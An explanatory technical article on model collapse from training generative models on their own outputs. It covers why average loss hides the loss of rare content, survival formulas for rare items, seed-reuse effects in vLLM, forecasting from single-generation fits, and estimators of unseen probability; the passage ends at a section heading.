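# Detecting early degradation from training on model-generated data: metrics, alarms and their limits

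## How training on model output degrades a model, and why average scores react late

Model collapse is the cumulative degradation of generative models (programs that learn from examples to produce text, images or other data) when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. Some developers train on model output deliberately, because machine-written text is cheap and human-written text is limited. Others do it by accident when they collect training text from the web, where a growing share of the text is machine-written.

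Synthetic data are text, images or other data that a model produced and that a developer then uses to train a model. A feedback loop forms when a model's outputs enter the training data of its successors. Each round of the loop, in which one model produces data and the next trains on them, is called a generation. The damage tends to begin with rare content, such as unusual words, obscure facts and uncommon kinds of image. Average test scores can stay level or even improve while this happens, so anyone who waits for the average to fall will notice the damage late. How often such loops do harm in realistic training is disputed, and depends heavily on how much human data remains.

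### A loop small enough to follow by hand

Take 100 human-written sentences about pets. Seventy mention a dog and 25 a cat. The other five mention a ferret, a gecko, a parrot, a tortoise and an axolotl, one each. The "model" is just a table of these frequencies. It produces synthetic data by drawing 100 animals at random according to the table, and the next model is the table of frequencies in that draw. One plausible run looks like this:

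| Data | Dog | Cat | Ferret | Gecko | Parrot | Tortoise | Axolotl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 71 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generation 2 | 68 | 28 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generation 3 | 70 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An animal with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of not appearing in the first sample of 100. On average, 3.2 of the five rare animals remain after one generation, 2.4 after two and 1.9 after three. Once an animal's probability falls to zero, it stays there, because no later model can draw an animal that is missing from its table.

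The rare part of a distribution is its tail, here the five uncommon pets. The tail mass is the total probability that a model or dataset gives to a tail fixed in advance. In this run it falls only from 5% to 4%, because the surviving uncommon pets gain most of the probability that the lost ones had. The support is the set of outcomes to which a model gives any appreciable probability, and it shrinks much more, from seven animals to four. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* summed over the outcomes, measures how widely probability is spread, and it falls from 0.83 to 0.76. These three measures of the same loss change by quite different amounts, while the shares of dogs and cats show only ordinary fluctuation.

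### Three sources of error

The only source of error in the pet example is that the samples are finite. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the primary cause of collapse. If a dataset has *M* items, an outcome with probability below 1/*M* will appear less than once on average, so the next model may have no examples of it to learn from. The error disappears only as the sample size goes to infinity.

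Their second source is functional expressivity error, which comes from the limits of the model class. For example, a single bell curve can't match data with two separate peaks, even with unlimited data. The third, functional approximation error, comes from imperfect training. The learning procedure or its objective may favour some solutions over others, even with infinite data and a model flexible enough to fit them. These errors can compound over generations. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, since it can fit the previous generation's noise as well as the signal.

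The paper proves that in the simplest case, a table of frequencies whose only error comes from sampling, the loop ends with a single outcome. Eventually one draw contains only that outcome, and every later draw must repeat it. The chance that a given outcome is the last one left equals its original probability, so the pet loop has a 70% chance of ending with only dogs. The proof assumes that every dataset comes entirely from the newest model, a condition that the original article misprinted and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*. The proof reveals little about how long the loop takes to end, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus.

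A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers often adjust these probabilities to make likely tokens even more likely before generating text. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that such settings prune rare events from the generated corpus, which then becomes the next training set.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

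Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had released publicly. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. Each synthetic dataset was as large as the original. They ran the loop for nine generations and repeated each version five times with different random seeds.

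They measured perplexity on the real wikitext2 test set. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, and lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, according to the paper. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

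Scoring the generated text with the first model, which had trained on real data, gave the more useful result for detection. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to more and more of the text, but a few sequences also appeared that it would almost never have produced. These sequences were new errors and did not replace the rare human content that had disappeared. Shumailov and colleagues report that the ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. When the team penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original, so this kind of repetition was not the whole explanation for the degradation.

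Part of the shift in this experiment may come from how the team generated text rather than from learning. They used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the others, so it favours predictable text even when the model is perfect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that, in an earlier version of the paper reporting the experiment, test perplexity rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. They argue that this is not collapse under several common definitions.

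### Early and late collapse, replacement and accumulation

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight meanings of the term, some of which conflict. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues still describe the empirical work as fragmented, with varying measures of collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has far less variety, so the loss of quality is obvious. A detection method gives early warning only if it raises an alarm during the first stage.

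The other distinction is whether each generation's data replace the earlier data (replacement) or are added to them (accumulation). Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two regimes using language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, training each generation from scratch on simple children's stories. Under replacement, test loss rose for every architecture and size, while under accumulation it stayed level or fell. Purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still led to degradation, though more slowly than replacement, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the difference.

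A stable average loss does not rule out degradation, though. In the same paper, test error rose only slowly for image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces. The models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories.

### Why the average barely moves

A language model's loss, or surprise, on an item that occurs is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave that item. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Each extra nat of loss means that the model gave the item a probability about 2.7 times smaller. The expected loss on real data is the average loss over all items, weighted by how often each occurs in that data.

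Suppose rare content makes up 0.1% of real data, and a model at first gives it exactly that total probability. Some generations later, the model gives every rare item a tenth of its former probability and scales up the probabilities of everything else so that the total stays 1.

1. Each rare item now costs ln 10 = 2.3026 nats more. Rare items are 0.001 of the data, so they add 0.001 × 2.3026 = 0.0023 nats to the average.
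2. The model's tail mass has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0001, so everything else has grown from 0.999 to 0.9999, a factor of 1.0009. Each common item therefore costs ln 1.0009 = 0.0009 nats less. Common items are 0.999 of the data, so they take 0.0009 nats off the average.
3. The net rise is 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats.

A perplexity of 20 would become 20.03, even though almost everything in the tail has gone. 99.9% of the test data score slightly better than before. Schaeffer and colleagues separate population risk, the expected loss over all real data, from tail risk, the expected loss on rare data alone. The tail risk rises by 2.3 nats, about 1,600 times the rise in population risk. Even if the rare content became a thousand times rarer, the average loss would rise by only 0.0059 nats.

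The second step assumes that the freed probability goes to common, well-formed content, which may be too optimistic. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured what happens over a single generation. They used a GPT-2 model as the source of an artificial language, so that they could compute the exact probability of every sentence, and trained new models on a million of its sentences. The new models gave too little probability to unseen sentences, especially the rarest ones, and too much to garbled sequences rather than to common sentences. If the freed probability goes to garbled sequences, the offset in the second step disappears and the average rises by the full 0.0023 nats, which is still tiny.

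Whether a rise of 0.0014 nats can be detected depends on how much the loss varies for other reasons. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) lists the order of the data, the random starting weights and the finite size of the test set as sources of noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports repeated training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three independently drawn pools of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of the loss across pools ranged from 0.00021 to 0.00318 nats over four training set-ups, and exceeded 0.0014 in two of them. In the set-up with the least variation, a careful observer would notice the rise but could not tell what caused it, because changing the batch size and learning rate in the same experiments moved the loss by 0.024 nats.

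The same thing happens with scores other than loss. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer subtype. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model kept to the required answer format for generations while its factual accuracy declined. When half of its training data was synthetic, it answered one question on ancient Indian religion correctly with probability 0.95 after one generation, but gave a wrong answer with probability 0.98 after eleven.

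### What an early warning needs

Detecting early degradation requires a quantity that responds to changes in the tail, such as the tail mass of a fixed list of rare words, the entropy of a model's predictions, or a distance between embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. The measurements are comparable only if every generation of the model receives the same fixed set of inputs, called an anchor set.

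Drift is a measured change in a distribution relative to a stated baseline, whether or not the change is harmful. The best baseline is usually a clean reference, meaning data of known human or real-world origin. A poor baseline can make a degrading model appear to improve. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a half-billion-parameter model on biographies it had written itself, starting each one from the opening words of a human biography. Over five rounds, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but it was computed on each round's own training data, so the improvement means only that the synthetic biographies had become easier to predict. Meanwhile, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, dropped from 42% to 32%, and the gap between men and women in how well the model recognised their occupations widened.

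Then someone has to choose a threshold, the value at which drift sets off an alarm, and measure the lead time, the number of generations between the alarm and degradation by a stated performance criterion. Zhang (2026) does this for small models in *Silent Collapse*. The alarm goes off when average entropy on the anchor set falls below half its starting value, with a second internal signal as a fallback in ambiguous cases. A model counts as degraded when its perplexity on validation text passes five times its best value so far and never recovers. In five runs on children's stories, the alarm came a median of two generations before degradation.

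How much warning entropy gives depends on how failure is defined. In Zhang's run with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64 in two generations while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, so entropy worsened first. Entropy dropped below half its starting value at generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum at generation 7, a lead time of three generations. But perplexity had already reached 50.1 at generation 4, so the lead time is zero if failure means being worse than the original model. In a parallel run with 10% real text, the same entropy threshold would have raised a false alarm at generation 2, since perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended slightly better than it started.

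The last requirement is a response, such as returning to an earlier model or dataset, or increasing the share of human text. Xie and Hu tie their monitoring signals to thresholds and rollback for this reason. How much time there is to respond depends on the remedy. Zhang tried to repair four checkpoints from a single run on the children's stories. After 400 training steps with 0.5% real text, the models from generations 2 and 4 had perplexities of 64 and 57, while those from generations 6 and 8 had perplexities of 92 and 124. After 1,600 steps with 10% real text, all four were between 37 and 41.

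## How fast rare content disappears, and forecasting the loss before retraining

In the simplest feedback loop, where sampling is the only source of error, one can calculate how fast rare content should disappear. This rate is a useful baseline for monitoring because it shows the loss to expect from chance. If rare words disappear much faster, something other than chance is removing them.

### How long a rare item lasts

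Suppose each dataset in a resampling loop like the pet example has *n* items. An item that occurs λ times has a frequency of λ/*n*, so its count in the next dataset is λ on average. For a rare item, this count closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of rare, independent events, so the chance that the item doesn't appear at all is about e<sup>−λ</sup>.

For later rounds it helps to treat each occurrence as the ancestor of a line of copies. An occurrence leaves one copy in the next dataset on average, but it may leave none or several. Write *g*<sub>k</sub> for the chance that a single occurrence still has copies *k* − 1 rounds later. Then *g*<sub>1</sub> = 1, and

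*g*<sub>k+1</sub> = 1 − exp(−*g*<sub>k</sub>),

because the number of first-round copies whose own lines last long enough follows a Poisson distribution with mean *g*<sub>k</sub>. By the same reasoning, an item that occurs λ times survives *k* rounds with probability

1 − exp(−λ*g*<sub>k</sub>).

Suresh and colleagues proved that this formula is exact when the size of each dataset follows a Poisson distribution. When the size is fixed, the formula gives a lower bound on survival, which is nearly exact for rare items. *g* is 1 in the first round, then falls to 0.632, 0.469 and 0.374 in the next three, and reaches 0.172 in the tenth.

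| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 60% |

Words that occurred once give the earliest signal, since more than a third of them disappear in the first round. Almost none of the words that occurred ten times disappear in the first three rounds, and it takes about 27 rounds for half of them to be lost. A watch list of moderately rare words would therefore raise the alarm late.

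Adding up the survival probabilities of all the words gives the expected number of distinct words that remain after *k* rounds. Anyone with the original word counts can calculate this before training any model. Suresh and colleagues compared the prediction with results from simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it. They trained the models on the WikiText-2 corpus and generated a million tokens per round. The bounds stayed tight even for models that use several preceding words, which the proof doesn't cover.

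Unlike a frequency table, a neural language model almost never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so a lost word can in principle return. It also learns about rare words partly from similar common ones. An observer can't directly see which rare items have survived, and estimating their frequencies from samples is a separate problem. The formula is best read as the loss that sampling alone would cause.

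### Why total tail mass can stay level

Under plain resampling, the expected tail mass never changes, which limits its use as a quantity to monitor. If a fixed set of rare items has total probability *q*, a sample of *n* items contains *nq* of them on average, so the next table also gives the set a probability of *q* on average. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the general result that every generation's table is an unbiased estimate of the original distribution.

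Suppose a corpus of 100,000 words includes 1,000 words that occur once each, so its tail mass is 1%. After ten rounds, about 158 of these words remain. The survivors occur about 6.3 times each on average, so together they still make up about 1% of the corpus. Chance moves the total by about 0.1 percentage points. A monitor of total tail mass would therefore show nothing unusual after 84% of the rare words had disappeared.

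Measures of overall diversity do little better. Seddik and colleagues use the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from a model give the same outcome. One minus this sum is the chance that they differ, and its expected value is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/*n* each round. This is because two draws from the new table trace back to the same training item with probability 1/*n*, and then they must match. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old table.

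In the loop of 100 pet sentences, the chance that two draws differ starts at 0.447 and averages 0.404 after ten rounds, a fall of about 10%. Meanwhile, the expected number of kinds of rare pet that remain falls from five to about 0.8. With 100,000 items per round, the chance that two draws differ would fall by only 0.01% in ten rounds, because it depends mostly on common items.

These rates depend on *n*, which for a language model can be far smaller than the size of the corpus. Seddik and colleagues analyse the distribution of the next token after one context, so *n* is the number of training examples with that context. For a phrase that appears 50 times in a corpus of billions of words, *n* is 50. The expected time until only one continuation remains is between order *n* and order *n*<sup>2</sup> generations by their bounds, and their simulations suggest that it is close to order *n*. Continuations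 of uncommon prompts should therefore lose their variety long before continuations of common ones.

Low-temperature and truncated sampling behave differently because they remove probability from the tail in every run. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the five rare pets fall from 5% of the distribution to 0.93% in one round and 0.08% in two, before any sampling error. Truncated sampling discards unlikely options altogether. Top-p sampling, a common form, keeps the most probable options until their total reaches a chosen level. If that level is 95%, dogs and cats reach it exactly, and all five rare pets disappear at once.

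Total tail mass is a good signal of loss caused by the sampling settings, which larger samples don't reduce. Tracking tail mass alongside the number of distinct rare items that survive helps identify the cause of a loss. If both fall, the sampling settings are a likely cause, but if the number falls while the mass stays level, chance is enough to explain it.

### Random error and consistent error

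A bell curve shows the same gap between the average outcome and the typical one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a loop that estimates the variance of a bell curve with a known mean from 100 samples, draws the next 100 samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. The true variance is 1. Over many rounds, the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 100%, but the expected variance stays at 1 because a few runs end with enormous variances. Of 10,000 simulated runs, about 10% had a variance below 0.05 after 100 rounds and over 70% did after 500, while the largest variance exceeded 10,000. An average over many runs would hide the usual outcome, and a developer normally has only one run to look at.

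The constant-mass result holds for a frequency table because the table copies the sample exactly. It does not hold for a bell curve, which has no separate entry for its tail. In a typical run of Xu and colleagues' loop, the variance is about 0.37 after 100 rounds, and the share of outcomes more than three original standard deviations from the mean has fallen from 0.27% to less than 0.0001%. Total tail mass would therefore be an excellent monitor for a bell curve. Neural networks do not closely resemble either case, so whether their tail mass holds steady under plain sampling has to be measured.

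Larger samples slow this down. For a bell curve, Suresh and colleagues show that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after *k* rounds with probability at most (σ<sub>0</sub>/ε) exp(−*k*/(4*n* − 1)), where σ<sub>0</sub> is the starting standard deviation and *n* is the sample size. The number of rounds needed to guarantee collapse under this bound grows in proportion to *n*.

Xu and colleagues ask how fast the samples must grow to prevent collapse. When the loop estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, each round adds 1/*n*<sub>t</sub> to the expected squared error, where *n*<sub>t</sub> is the size of that round's sample. If every sample has the same size, the total error grows without limit. If each sample is twice as large as the one before, the total never exceeds 2/*n*, where *n* is the size of the initial real sample. That is twice the error from the real data alone. For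 unbiased estimates, preventing collapse requires samples to grow slightly faster than in proportion to the round number *t*, such as *t*<sup>1.1</sup>. Few developers would want to keep increasing samples this fast indefinitely, but the result implies that two loops with different sample schedules need different baselines for drift.

The requirement becomes stricter when errors are consistently in the same direction. One of their simulations compares two estimators with the same expected squared error in each round, 0.01 per coordinate, so they would look equally accurate in a test of any single round. The first uses 100 samples and has no bias. The second uses 200 samples but adds 1/√200, or about 0.07, to every estimate. After 100 rounds, the first is typically about 1 unit from the truth in each coordinate because its random errors have largely cancelled. The second is about 7 units away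 because its bias accumulates.

According to Xu and colleagues, increasing the sample size fast enough can prevent collapse if the bias shrinks as samples grow, but no schedule of sample sizes can prevent it if the bias stays fixed. Truncated sampling has a fixed bias because the cut-off removes the same part of the tail however many samples are drawn.

### When the same random draws return

Real pipelines can also turn random error into consistent error by accident. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such accident to the random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. They used vLLM, a program for running language models. When a user gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, all the outputs use the same random draw at any given position. Reusing the seed in the next generation repeats those draws.

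To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. If the same draws are repeated across texts, a token that gets a very small number at the fourteenth position will be picked there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts raises the token's probability, so it is picked by a wider margin when the same draws are used again. Each text is a correct sample from the starting model, so checking outputs individually would not catch the fault.

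Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the continuations, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They then measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct. This fraction began between 0.98 and 1 in every case, and the table gives its value for two models after three generations.

| How seeds were assigned | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
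|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, the same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed for all prompts, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A separate seed per prompt, the same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A separate seed per prompt, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fast loss occurred only when all prompts shared the same draws and those draws recurred. In the StableLM-2 run, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 samples before any training, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The theory of independent samples does not predict such a rapid change.

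Seven models from five families lost diversity in this way, ending between 0.045 and 0.38, whereas all seven ended at 0.98 or above with separate seeds. The weights were also damaged. When Liu and Han gave the degraded StableLM-2 model a separate seed for each prompt, distinct sequences recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every sample still appeared in 46% of samples.

A warning sign was available before the first round of retraining. In five of the models, 6% to 9% of the samples drawn with a shared seed began with the same three words as another sample, compared with at most 0.3% when each prompt had its own seed. Checking for this takes very little computation. Liu and Han also found the same seeding pattern in the code that Kazdan and colleagues published in 2025 for their model-collapse experiments. In one round of the released data from Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion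 parameters, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that one call with a shared seed produces. This doesn't establish how much of the behaviour reported in those experiments came from the seeds.

At a temperature of 0.7, the StableLM-2 model lost variety slowly whether or not the prompts shared a seed. With separate seeds, its fraction of distinct sequences fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six generations. At a temperature of 1, the fraction stayed at 0.999 for five generations. The decline at 0.7 is consistent with a systematic loss from sharper sampling, but the fraction of distinct sequences measures repetition and gives little information about which rare words or facts survive. All the runs also used top-p sampling at 95% and repetition penalties, so even the runs at temperature 1 were not plain resampling.

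The measure also missed degradation in Granite-3.3-2B. With separate seeds, the model's score stayed near 1 while its text turned into incoherent words and then strings of punctuation. The text's perplexity under GPT-2-large rose from 104 to 669 in two generations. Most of these results come from a single run per condition, on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Forecasting six rounds from single-generation fits

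The formulas so far assume that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A real generator may exaggerate, neglect or distort rare content, and theory alone can't predict how it will respond. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measure this response directly and use probability theory to calculate the effects of sampling exactly.

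Each model in the loop trains on 128 examples. A fixed number are fresh real examples, and the rest come from the previous model. Random noise may alter some or all of the synthetic examples before training. A run fails if, after six rounds, a chosen rare region's share of the generator's output is less than half its share of the reference data. The aim is to forecast the probability of failure for untested combinations of real-data amount, rarity and noise.

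1. They run a modest number of short loops at a few settings and save the outputs, which supply realistic synthetic examples.
2. From these and real examples they assemble training sets with a known number of rare items. They train a new model once on each set and record how much rare content it produces. This gives a distribution of responses for each count, since two models trained on the same number of rare items can differ.
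3. For each response, they calculate the exact distribution of the number of rare items in the next training set. Suppose that 40 of the 128 examples are real, with 5% of them rare, and that the current model produces rare items 3% of the time. The next set then contains the sum of two random counts, one from 40 draws at 5% and one from 88 draws at 3%. The average is 4.6 rare items, compared with 6.4 in a fully real set, and the chance of none at all is 0.9%. Noisy synthetic examples form a third group with their own rate.
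4. Averaging over the responses gives the probability of moving from any count to any other in one round. They apply these probabilities repeatedly to carry the initial counts forward to the sixth round.
5. For each possible final count, the single-generation fits show how often a model fails. Weighting those failure rates by the probability of each count gives the forecast.

The counts are so small that forecasts are more accurate with the exact distribution than with a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues tested the count law on a simple artificial learner at 2,178 settings. Its forecasts of the failure probability were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 1.85 when they used a bell curve instead.

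They then fixed their forecasts in advance and compared them with independent six-round runs of ten kinds of generator, all trained on points in a plane with one common cluster and one rare one. For nine of the ten, the average error was 2.60 to 5.69 points. Ignoring how noise changes a model's response raised the errors for the same nine to 9.45 to 23.50 points. In one setting with a standard diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, the forecast was 25.6% and the observed failure rate was 26.4%. Concentrating the same noise variance in a quarter of the synthetic examples raised the forecast to 50.2% and the observed rate to 52.4%, so total noise alone is a poor guide to risk.

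The forecast had an average error of 16.38 points for the tenth generator, a diffusion model using the standard form of a faster sampling method called DDIM. The forecast assumes that a model trained on a given number of rare items responds in roughly the same way in every generation. With standard DDIM, the rare items became stranger from round to round even though their count stayed the same, and by the sixth round 47.4% of the points on the rare side were outliers. A shortened version of the sampler kept outliers to 12.5% and reduced the error to 4.91 points.

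Zhang and colleagues propose checking for this problem by tracking how the typical share of the rare examples changes between the third and fifth rounds. The check clearly identifies standard DDIM, but they had used DDIM and four other generators to set its thresholds. It was less decisive on five further generators, predicting that four would be stable when only two of those met every accuracy criterion. Forecast errors were still below 6 points for all five. The check also requires several rounds of retraining, which loses some of the advantage of forecasting from single fits.

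### A rare region can grow while its core shrinks

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a rare region, which contains everything that counts as the rare type, from its core, which contains only characteristic examples. Their image experiment uses Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, with T-shirts as the common type and bags as the rare one. The region contains every image that a fixed classifier labels as a bag. The core contains the images whose bag score is at least the median for correctly classified real bags.

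In one setting, bags made up 20% of the reference data, and each round combined 72 real images with 56 synthetic ones. Noise was added to the compressed codes from which the generator produces the synthetic images. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share, compared with 82% in runs without the noise.

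The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier accepted as bags, which raised the bag share of the returned images by 2.26 percentage points per round. It also made typical bags less typical, which lowered the core's share by 3.74 points. Someone monitoring only the number of bags would have seen a slight improvement. The replacements came from outside the rare group, whereas in the frequency table a few surviving words take over the probability of the lost ones.

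The 57% is an average over runs. A run again counted as a failure if its share was less than half the reference share. Of the noisy runs, 35.4% failed, close to the forecast of 34.6%. When Zhang and colleagues used responses measured without noise, the forecast was only 8.8%. Changing how synthetic data is processed can therefore make an earlier calibration badly misleading, even if the generator and the amount of real data stay the same.

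A count of the whole region is sometimes not enough to forecast core loss. When the two clusters in the plane were farther apart, forecasts based on that count alone had errors of up to 8.1 points. Adding counts for the core and for a smaller area inside it reduced the error for every generator. But the finer counts made forecasts worse in the image experiment without noise, where there were too few fits for each combination of counts.

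The method takes less compute than running every loop in full, but it still requires thousands of fits. On the images without added noise, 5,694 single-generation fits gave an average error of 3.96 points, while interpolating between complete loops gave 6.36 points after 18,816 fits. Thousands of fits are manageable when each uses 128 small images, but infeasible for a large language model. The count calculation in the third step requires no training. A developer who knows the mix of real and synthetic data, and how often the current model produces a rare category, can calculate the chance that the next training set will contain too few examples of it. The calculation is worth doing separately for the typical examples, which may run short first.

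## Measuring the loss of rare content in a sample

Anyone monitoring a model has to estimate how much rare content it has lost from a limited sample of its outputs. Five kinds of estimate are common. All five can change even when the model hasn't, if someone alters the prompts, output length or sampling temperature.

### The share of outputs in a fixed tail

The simplest way to estimate the share of outputs that contain rare content is to fix a list of rare items in advance from a clean reference, then check *N* outputs against it. If *x* of them contain a listed item, the estimated share is *x*/*N*. Its standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*), where *q* is the true share. If the true share is 5%, the standard error with 1,000 outputs is 0.7 percentage points.

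Like total tail mass under plain resampling, this share can stay level while most of the listed items disappear. It can also fall when nothing has changed. Suppose the list contains every word that occurs once in a reference corpus of 100,000 words. Some of these words are much rarer than 1 in 100,000 and are on the list by chance. If 6,000 words occur once and 2,000 occur twice, the listed words make up 6% of the corpus, but Good–Turing estimation (explained below) gives a true share of about 2 × 2,000/100,000, or 4%. A fresh sample of human text would therefore seem to have lost a third of its tail. To avoid this, an evaluator can choose the list from one half of the reference data and measure its baseline share on the other half.

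### Counts of distinct items

Counting distinct items requires only the model's outputs. The type–token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-*n* is the same ratio for sequences of *n* words. The number of words that occur exactly once is more sensitive than either ratio to changes in rare words.

These counts depend heavily on sample size. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) summarises Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a corpus of *N* words grows roughly as *N*<sup>β</sup>, with β between 0.4 and 0.7. The type–token ratio therefore shrinks as *N*<sup>β−1</sup>, and doubling the sample lowers it by 19% to 34%. Two generations are comparable only if their samples contain the same number of words.

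Errors also count as variety, because each misspelling or invented name is a new item. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, when they trained models repeatedly on machine-written scientific abstracts. After a few rounds, the models were filling abstracts with web addresses. The team replaced every address with the same placeholder before counting, because each new address would otherwise have raised the score. Counting only words from a reference vocabulary gives similar protection, but it also excludes legitimate new words.

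### The Good–Turing estimate of unseen probability

Good–Turing estimation uses the items seen once to estimate how much probability lies on items that the sample lacks altogether. If φ<sub>1</sub> items occur exactly once in a sample of size *n*, the estimate is

φ<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians also credit Alan Turing. It works because each item in the sample can be treated as if it were the next draw. When an item is removed, the rest of the sample contains another of the same kind unless that item occurred only once. The share of items that occurred only once therefore estimates how often one more draw would be of a new kind.

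Five animals appear only once in the pet example's 100 human sentences, so the estimated chance that another human sentence would mention a new animal is 5%. For the three synthetic datasets, the estimates are 2%, 1% and 0%, which happen to be exactly right in this run. For example, the human table gave tortoises and axolotls a combined 2%, and neither appears in the generation 1 data. The tail mass fell far less than these estimates did over the same three generations.

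The estimate also depends on the sample size. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) compared extracts from *A Tale of Two Cities* with the word frequencies of the whole novel. Words missing from a 600-word extract made up about 45% of the novel's text, compared with about 10% for a 19,200-word extract. A model that produces more garbled words will also get a higher estimate, so a rise is not necessarily an improvement.

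### Why tokens are not independent draws

The formula assumes that each item is drawn independently, but a story that mentions an axolotl once will probably mention it again. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) give an example in *Next-token functional estimation* where this kind of dependence ruins the estimate. They study the surprise probability, the chance that the next item in a sequence hasn't appeared before.

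In their example, a process picks a label at random from a very large set, outputs it between 2 and ℓ times, and then picks another. Every complete run contains at least two copies of its label, so only the first and last runs, which the sample may cut short, can contribute a label seen once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next item is new is therefore at most 2/*n*, a bound that shrinks as the sample grows. But a new run begins with probability 2/(ℓ + 2) at each step, and its label is almost always new. With ℓ = 4 and 10,000 items, the estimate is at most 0.02%, while the true probability is about 33%.

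They correct this by leaving out a window instead of a single item. For each position *i*, they check whether its item appears outside the τ positions from *i* to *i* + τ − 1. The estimate is the fraction of positions for which it doesn't. When τ is at least ℓ, the first copy in each run counts as new if its label appears in no other run. Later copies don't count, because the first copy lies outside their windows, so the estimate is correct. Setting τ = 1 gives the Good–Turing estimate.

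Dependence also reduces the amount of information in a sample. In a Markov chain, each step depends only on the one before, and the mixing time *T* is roughly the number of steps until the starting point has little effect on the current state. Nakul and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to *T*/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. By this measure, 200,000 tokens with a mixing time of 50 provide about as much information as 4,000 independent draws.

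The correction may matter little for ordinary vocabulary. When Pananjady and colleagues tried a similar method on *A Tale of Two Cities*, its error was similar at every window size they considered. Names, technical terms and catchphrases probably cluster more strongly than ordinary words do.

When outputs are generated separately, a natural window is the whole output. The estimate is then the share of words that appear in only one output. The ordinary formula ignores a surname that occurs six times in one story and nowhere else, but this version counts all six occurrences. The outputs must still be independent of one another, which a shared random seed would prevent.

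### The slope and cutoff of the word-frequency curve

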